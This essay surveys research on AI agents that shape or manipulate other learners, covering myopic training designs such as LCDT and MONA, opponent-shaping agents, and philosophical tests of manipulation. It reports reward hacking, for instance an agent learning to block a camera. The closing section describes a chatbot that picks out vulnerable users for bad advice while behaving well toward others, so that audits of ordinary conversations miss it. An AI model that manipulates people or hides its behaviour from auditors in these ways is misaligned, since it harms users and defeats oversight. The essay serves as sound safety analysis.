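An LCDT agent also deletes the links to its own future decisions, so it sees no benefit in rewriting its decision rule. In one test problem, ordinary CDT alters the model of HCH it is supposed to imitate so that HCH is easier to predict, while LCDT does not. A commenter suspected that any agent able to learn a causal model would realize that links were missing. Hubinger replied that the agent would know about the missing links and not care.

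That reply assumes the agent already follows LCDT, and Shimi and Hubinger offer no tested way to train one that does. Even a true LCDT agent could carry out long plans. If it expects its future self to continue what it starts, it might take the first step towards building a factory, as long as the result doesn't depend on another agent's decision. A designer could prevent this by fixing the agent's prior so that it expects to do nothing afterwards. But one commenter noted that the agent would then have no reason to think a problem through in stages.

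MONA restricts the training signal, but the trained model may have other sources of motivation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a strong character of its own might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never rewarded. A short-sighted agent can also stumble into a long-term hack if the first step happens to be rewarded immediately. However, they found that MONA can remove a learned hack as well as keep an agent from discovering one. When they started the box-pushing agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to stop.

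Selection among finished models could bring the incentive back. Demski argued in *Partial Agency* that a selection process can be indifferent to a channel of influence and still produce agents that aren't. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) tries to close this gap for a proposed system called Scientist AI. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the system's central predictor as able to forecast how an action would change the world but given no training reward for causing the change. Under the design, developers may not choose between versions of the predictor by their errors after release, because that would favour versions that made the world easier to predict, as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did. Predictors could still develop goals by accident during training. *Safety from Honesty* argues that training could favour a dangerous predictor only where the danger happened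 to correlate with something that training measured.

Developers also have to be willing to restrict their agents. The agent that refuses to push anyone into the river earns 1 point where its rival earns 10, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that agents trained with MONA will, almost by definition, collect less reward than agents trained in the ordinary way. Hutter's comparison of learning rules suggests that competing developers would choose the less restricted design. Accepting the lower reward makes most sense when a developer can't tolerate even rare failures and doesn't trust its monitors to catch them all.

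## When shaping counts as manipulation

Each of the restrictions just described makes an agent ignore some of its effects on people, on the assumption that it can't manipulate them through effects it ignores. Demski's *Partial Agency* lists not manipulating people as an example of partial agency. Taken strictly, this means that a partial agent becomes manipulative by gaining the ability to shape other learners.

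People who manipulate act in order to change someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) contrasts passengers who can't help bumping into each other on a crowded train with a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make the rival late for a job interview. An agent acts for the sake of an effect only if its choice depends on that effect. A naive learner doesn't meet this condition, since it would make the same update if it had no influence over the other agent. A LOLA agent's shaping term makes it choose updates for the sake of what the other agent will learn.

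ShapeLLM comes close to a controlled comparison. When two copies of the same language model were both naive learners, they ended up defecting against each other. When Garcia Segura and colleagues instead trained one copy on its total payoff over the other's whole course of learning, that copy got nearly all of the payoff.

The argument combines two claims: that shaping is enough for manipulation, and that manipulation can't happen without it. Both turn out to be false.

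### Shaping without manipulation

Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whatever its results. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* shows how broad this definition is with the example of a reinforcement learning system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. The definition would count this tutor as manipulative because it has an incentive to change what the student believes, yet it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. The paper adds that a person can consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender to get them to learn more maths.

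The tutor's good results don't fully explain why it seems innocent. The encyclopedia describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and improves the student's capacity for self-reflection. Both students are better off and both teachers plan around what their student will learn, so the cases differ only in the means the teachers use.

Credible promises are another counterexample. A shop that guarantees refunds chooses its policy by anticipating how customers will respond, as a Stackelberg leader does. The offer works only if customers know about it and believe it. Press and Dyson's extorter also commits to a way of reacting, and the same leader's equation describes both policies. Checking whether the follower gains doesn't separate them either, because the extorter's victim does better than under mutual defection but worse than under mutual cooperation.

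Some shapers leave both sides better off by any comparison. ShapeLLM's shaper led its partner to the better outcome in the stag hunt. In the token-collecting game, SHAPER's partner earned almost four times as much as it would have with another naive learner, after SHAPER had picked up most of the "defect" tokens. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions. By that distinction, SHAPER was closer to coercion because it limited its partner's options, even though the partner earned more.

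### Manipulation without shaping

The phone shop's sales program doesn't need to model how customers learn. It has data on how often customers buy after each description, and it treats those rates as fixed. It may never deal with the same customer twice. Like a Nash player, it best-responds to a fixed policy, and this leads it to exaggerate. The encyclopedia lists exaggerating an option's advantages among the ordinary manipulative tactics.

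The program could even manipulate by telling the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes.

A defender of Demski's idea could widen "shaping" to include any influence on others that the agent plans for. LCDT rules out all such influence, which removes the program's reason to exaggerate but also an agent's reason to ask someone to open a door. Both the liar and the person making the request act on a prediction of how the listener will respond. Widening the definition to cover the lie, which the narrow one leaves out, therefore also makes the request count as manipulation.

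Manipulative behaviour can also appear without any aim. Language models learn from novels and internet text that contain manipulation, and they can reproduce it when a prompt calls for it. For example, a model may write a guilt trip because similar sentences usually come next in such text. Training on existing text could not have rewarded the model for its effect on the reader, but the reader may still feel guilty.

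The hardest cases involve harm that nobody modelled. Recommenders trained on path-specific objectives still changed users' interests as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues' method can protect things that are hard to change by accident, which they compare to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives rough handling. If people's political beliefs are easy to change by accident, an agent that ignores its effect on them could do as much damage as one that tries to change them.

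A defender can reply that such damage is harm but not manipulation. That seems right for an honest forecaster whose warning sets off a bank run, but less convincing for a system whose owner ignores how it gets clicks. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent about whether their method reveals reasons to the people they influence. Marcia Baron, also a philosopher, holds that people can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so, and that being reckless about the means of pursuing an aim is enough.

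On these views, a system's failure to account for its effects on people may be a fault, whereas in the original argument it was an excuse. But software can't be careless in the ordinary sense, so the charge of carelessness applies to the people who chose to train and deploy it that way.

### Reason, trickery and pressure

No agreed definition of manipulation settles these cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and distinguish it from legitimate influence.

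The encyclopedia's running example is Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to give her and won't use force. He might charm her, make her feel guilty, nag, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. Philosophers want an account of manipulation that covers these tactics but excludes coercion and rational persuasion.

Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses reason. This fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, but none of Irving's tactics shuts down Tonya's deliberation completely. An influential version, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers misdirection well but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Counting any non-rational influence as manipulation would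 include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

On the trickery account, manipulators try to get someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt, or too much attention to something irrelevant. Deception is then a special case of manipulation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says it avoids the counterexamples that undermined its rivals, but argues that it fails in the cases that matter most. Peer pressure is one difficulty, because a teenager who gives in to it may have no false beliefs about what friends want or will do.

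The pressure account covers that case. On this account, manipulation falls between persuasion and coercion, and the manipulator makes refusing worse for the other person but not unbearable. In a standard example, a doctor lets a patient see that she will be upset if he declines a drug, and he takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several.

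Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but leaves open what the two have in common. The philosopher Robert Noggle recently argued that both work by inducing a mistake. A tricked person adopts a faulty state of mind, and a pressured person acts against their own better judgement. Others, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. Cohen holds that cases resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

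On most of these accounts, manipulation depends on what happens to the target's reasoning, so it matters little how many learning steps ahead the influencer planned. These accounts also assume that the target has reasons and beliefs. An opponent consisting of five probabilities of cooperating has neither, so saying that an extorter manipulates it is at most an analogy. The encyclopedia suggests that even between people, misdirection in games and athletic contests may not be wrong at all.

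### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Auditors of AI systems need a testable definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* identifies four candidate criteria and finds that each is hard to turn into such a definition.

The best-developed test concerns incentives. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over something, $X$, if it matters to the agent's payoff $U$ that its decision affects $X$. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be some alternative decision $d$ for which

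$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{X_d}\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[\,U\,\big].$$

Here $X_d$ is what $X$ would have been under decision $d$, and everything else stays as the agent's actual decision left it. In the phone shop, the program does best by exaggerating, which earns 8 points on average. If the description stayed exaggerated but customers reacted as they would have to an accurate one, the program would earn 3. The payoffs differ, so the program has an incentive to control what customers decide.

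Everitt and colleagues proved that the path test behind path-specific objectives, which looks for a route from the decision through $X$ to the payoff, is exact. In their example, a recommender's posts change a user's opinions, and the opinions change what the user clicks. To remove the incentive to change opinions, they suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Their definition of an incentive leaves out side effects, and the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. It also can't separate good influence from bad, because the maths tutor has the same kind of incentive over its student's knowledge.

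Having an incentive also differs from acting on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, from incentive, which concerns what the best policies would gain. Both require the same kind of path in the diagram, so the designer can rule out both if no such path exists. Even when there is a path, the agent may have influenced people by accident, for example while trying random actions early in training.

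*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests a practical test for intent, which is to change how a system's actions affect a person and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Chasnov and colleagues' machine would probably pass, since it reached its optimum from different starting points and reached new optima when the researchers moved them. Press and Dyson's fixed extorter would fail because it never adapts, so any intent behind the extortion belongs to the person who wrote the policy.

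Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in being covert. Someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully accepts it is being persuaded, and someone who knows about it without accepting it is being coerced. It is hard to decide how much a person has to know before an influence stops being covert. People may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that any system is operating. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is unreliable, because the question may prompt them to report one they hadn't noticed.

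Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the choice of comparison often decides the answer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Google DeepMind researchers, therefore distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from subverting someone's reasoning and, by the paper's definition, is present in every case of manipulation. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The paper contrasts this with Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

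The researchers tested the distinction on 10,101 people in nine studies. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive. A control group read cards slanted towards one option but didn't talk to the model. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Tests that count only tactics could therefore rank the same systems differently from tests that count only results. The success measure also included any change produced by good arguments.

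### Gaining more than commitment allows

The Stackelberg value, which Hartline uses to judge learning rules, could also mark the boundary of manipulation, and applying this test doesn't require knowing any agent's mental states. The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can get openly, from a follower that sees its policy and responds as well as possible. If a leader gets more than this, the excess comes from a fault in how the follower learns.

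This comparison is precise and doesn't condemn the shaper in the stag hunt. But it permits extortion, since the extorter's whole advantage comes from commitment. It also requires the follower to have fixed payoffs. When an assistant converts Bob to conspiracy theories, it changes what Bob values, so no single follower's best response could set the boundary.

### The cases side by side

The last column lists the tests that each case meets. It mentions intent only where the answer differs from the one for incentives.

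| Case | What the influencer held fixed | Who gained | What the influenced party could see | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor | How the student learns | Both | The exercises and their purpose | Incentive only |
| Exaggerating sales program | How customers respond to descriptions | The shop | The description, but not that it was exaggerated | Incentive, covertness, trickery; usually harm |
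| Extorter facing students | Its own policy; it modelled nobody | The extorter earned more than the student, but less than generous programs did | Every move, but not the rule behind them | Pressure; no intent in the program itself |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper, prisoner's dilemma | How its opponent learned | The shaper; its opponent got less than mutual defection pays | The rules and the last round | Incentive, harm, more than commitment allows |
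| The same method, stag hunt | How its opponent learned | Both | The rules and the last round | Incentive only |
| Seller facing a learning buyer | How the buyer learned | The seller took almost everything | Every price, but not the plan | Incentive, more than commitment allows; trickery and harm disputable |
| Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment | How people responded to each rule | The machine; people did worse than at the start, but better than against an unmoving machine | Their own cost | Incentive, covertness; harm depends on the comparison |
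| Dezfouli and colleagues' reward program | How people learned from rewards | The program; people lost little | Rewards on the squares they chose | Incentive, covertness, trickery |
| Chatbot encouraging a harmful habit | The conversation so far and how users rate | The model's ratings rose; the user was worse off | The whole reply, but not the training behind it | Incentive, trickery, harm; intent unclear |
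| Honest forecast that starts a bank run | The outcome | Nobody | The forecast | Harm only |

The incentive test flags eight of the ten cases, including the tutor, so it is more useful for choosing which cases to examine than for deciding which are manipulative. The innocent cases and the worrying ones each include both learning-aware shapers and agents that take the other party's behaviour as given.

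The tests can give different results for the seller and the chatbot. The seller hides no price and makes no false statement. Its buyer loses because it weighs past free rounds against current overpriced ones. The trickery account has trouble classing this as manipulation, since the buyer's records are accurate. The philosopher Joel Rudinow's early definition does better because it counts both deception and playing on a supposed weakness as manipulation. If the buyer were a person with a poor memory for when prices had changed, most people would probably agree with Rudinow.

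The chatbot's user reads every word and approves, so this looks like persuasion by the test of awareness and assent, unless the user must also know that ratings trained the model to agree. Either way, approval given after a flattering reply is weak assent, for the same reason that the converted Bob's assent is weak.

### People who responded well and were still steered

The tests give the most conflicting results for the people in the laboratory game. They moved the cursor to keep a bar small, responded almost perfectly, and ended up where the machine's cost was lowest.

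The trickery account does not easily explain what went wrong. The bar always showed the participant's true cost, and the participants were right that moving away from the final position would make it grow. The machine changed which action was best for them but left their reasoning intact. Under Raz's distinction, this is interference with options, which governments also do when they tax fuel. The machine's behavior also doesn't count as manipulation under the benchmark, because it earned no more than a leader could get by committing to the same rule.

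Whether the test shows harm depends on which baseline is used, the start of the experiment or a machine that never adapted.

The comparison with a fuel tax fails because the shaping was covert. Drivers know about the tax and can vote against it, but the participants saw neither the machine's actions nor any sign that something was responding to them. The philosopher Alan Strudler offers a more precise test, under which influence is manipulative if it works only because the target is unaware of how it works. This test gives different results for the two stages of the experiment.

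If the machine had stopped learning, a person who knew its final rule would still do best by staying where the machine had steered them. Disclosing the rule would change nothing, so the rule is not manipulative on Strudler's test.

To find that rule, however, the machine tried slightly different rules and compared the results. A participant who understood this could have kept the cursor still with almost no loss, and the machine would have learned nothing useful. The search succeeded because people didn't know that the machine was using their small adjustments to learn how to steer them. By Strudler's test, then, the machine manipulated people while it was learning. This conclusion follows from the formulas, and an experiment that told half the participants about the machine would show whether informed people really do keep still.

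The verdict concerns a mild case, because the researchers assigned the costs and nobody's pay depended on them. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the same methods could serve people, for example in an exoskeleton whose cost function reflects the wearer's effort. The device would steer the wearer just as firmly, but the wearer might welcome it, particularly if someone had explained how it worked. Chasnov and colleagues also write that such algorithms may need limits where a machine's goals conflict with people's.

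### What gives a shaper power over people

The evidence suggests that an agent's power to shape people depends less on how well it reasons than on how those people learn and what they can observe.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a competition to test whether current models of choice were accurate enough to engineer behaviour. Entrants designed schedules that placed exactly 25 rewards on each of two options across 100 trials, with the aim of making people favour one option. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

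*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry, a hand-written rule based on the idea that people like regularity. While a person kept choosing the target, the rule placed rewards there in an easily followed pattern, at intervals that slowly lengthened. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped, and it began again only after they had returned to the target for a while. The rule assigned the other option's rewards to trials when the person was unlikely to choose it, and left any remainder for the last trials.

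People chose the target 69.8 percent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues' program, which was trained on a model of human learning, reached 70 percent under a similar constraint. Nobody has compared the two directly, but the far more elaborate program did not produce an obviously larger effect. A competing schedule that was fixed in advance, regardless of what the participant did, finished only 3 to 8 percentage points behind the better of two versions of the winning rule. Much of the effect evidently came from how people learn from rewards, regardless of who or what placed them.

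The participants' own habits then strengthened the bias. Because they seldom tried the other option, they missed its rewards, and their experience seemed to confirm that it gave fewer. ShapeLLM's opponent probably kept cooperating for a similar reason. People who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else facing the winning rule. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that continued exploration protects a learner.

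Research on conversation has found similar results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that the amount of factual information in a model's replies did more to persuade people than the model's size or personalised messages. The evidence on personalisation is mixed, since Matz and colleagues found that AI messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

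Theory supports the same conclusion for learners in repeated games. In the long run, no leader can get much more than the Stackelberg value from a learner with no swap regret, but a seller can exploit a mean-based learner with a simple two-stage price. The follower's learning rule limits how much the leader can gain, and the leader's reasoning determines how close it gets to that limit.

Reasoning does help a shaper manipulate. M-FOS exploited LOLA by planning over many updates instead of one. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to pick out the 2 percent of users who would reward bad advice, which a fixed rule could not have done. A shaper that can tell people apart can look for those whose way of learning makes them most vulnerable and behave well with everyone else. The people it treats well then have no reason to suspect it, and an auditor who samples ordinary conversations will mostly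 see those people's.
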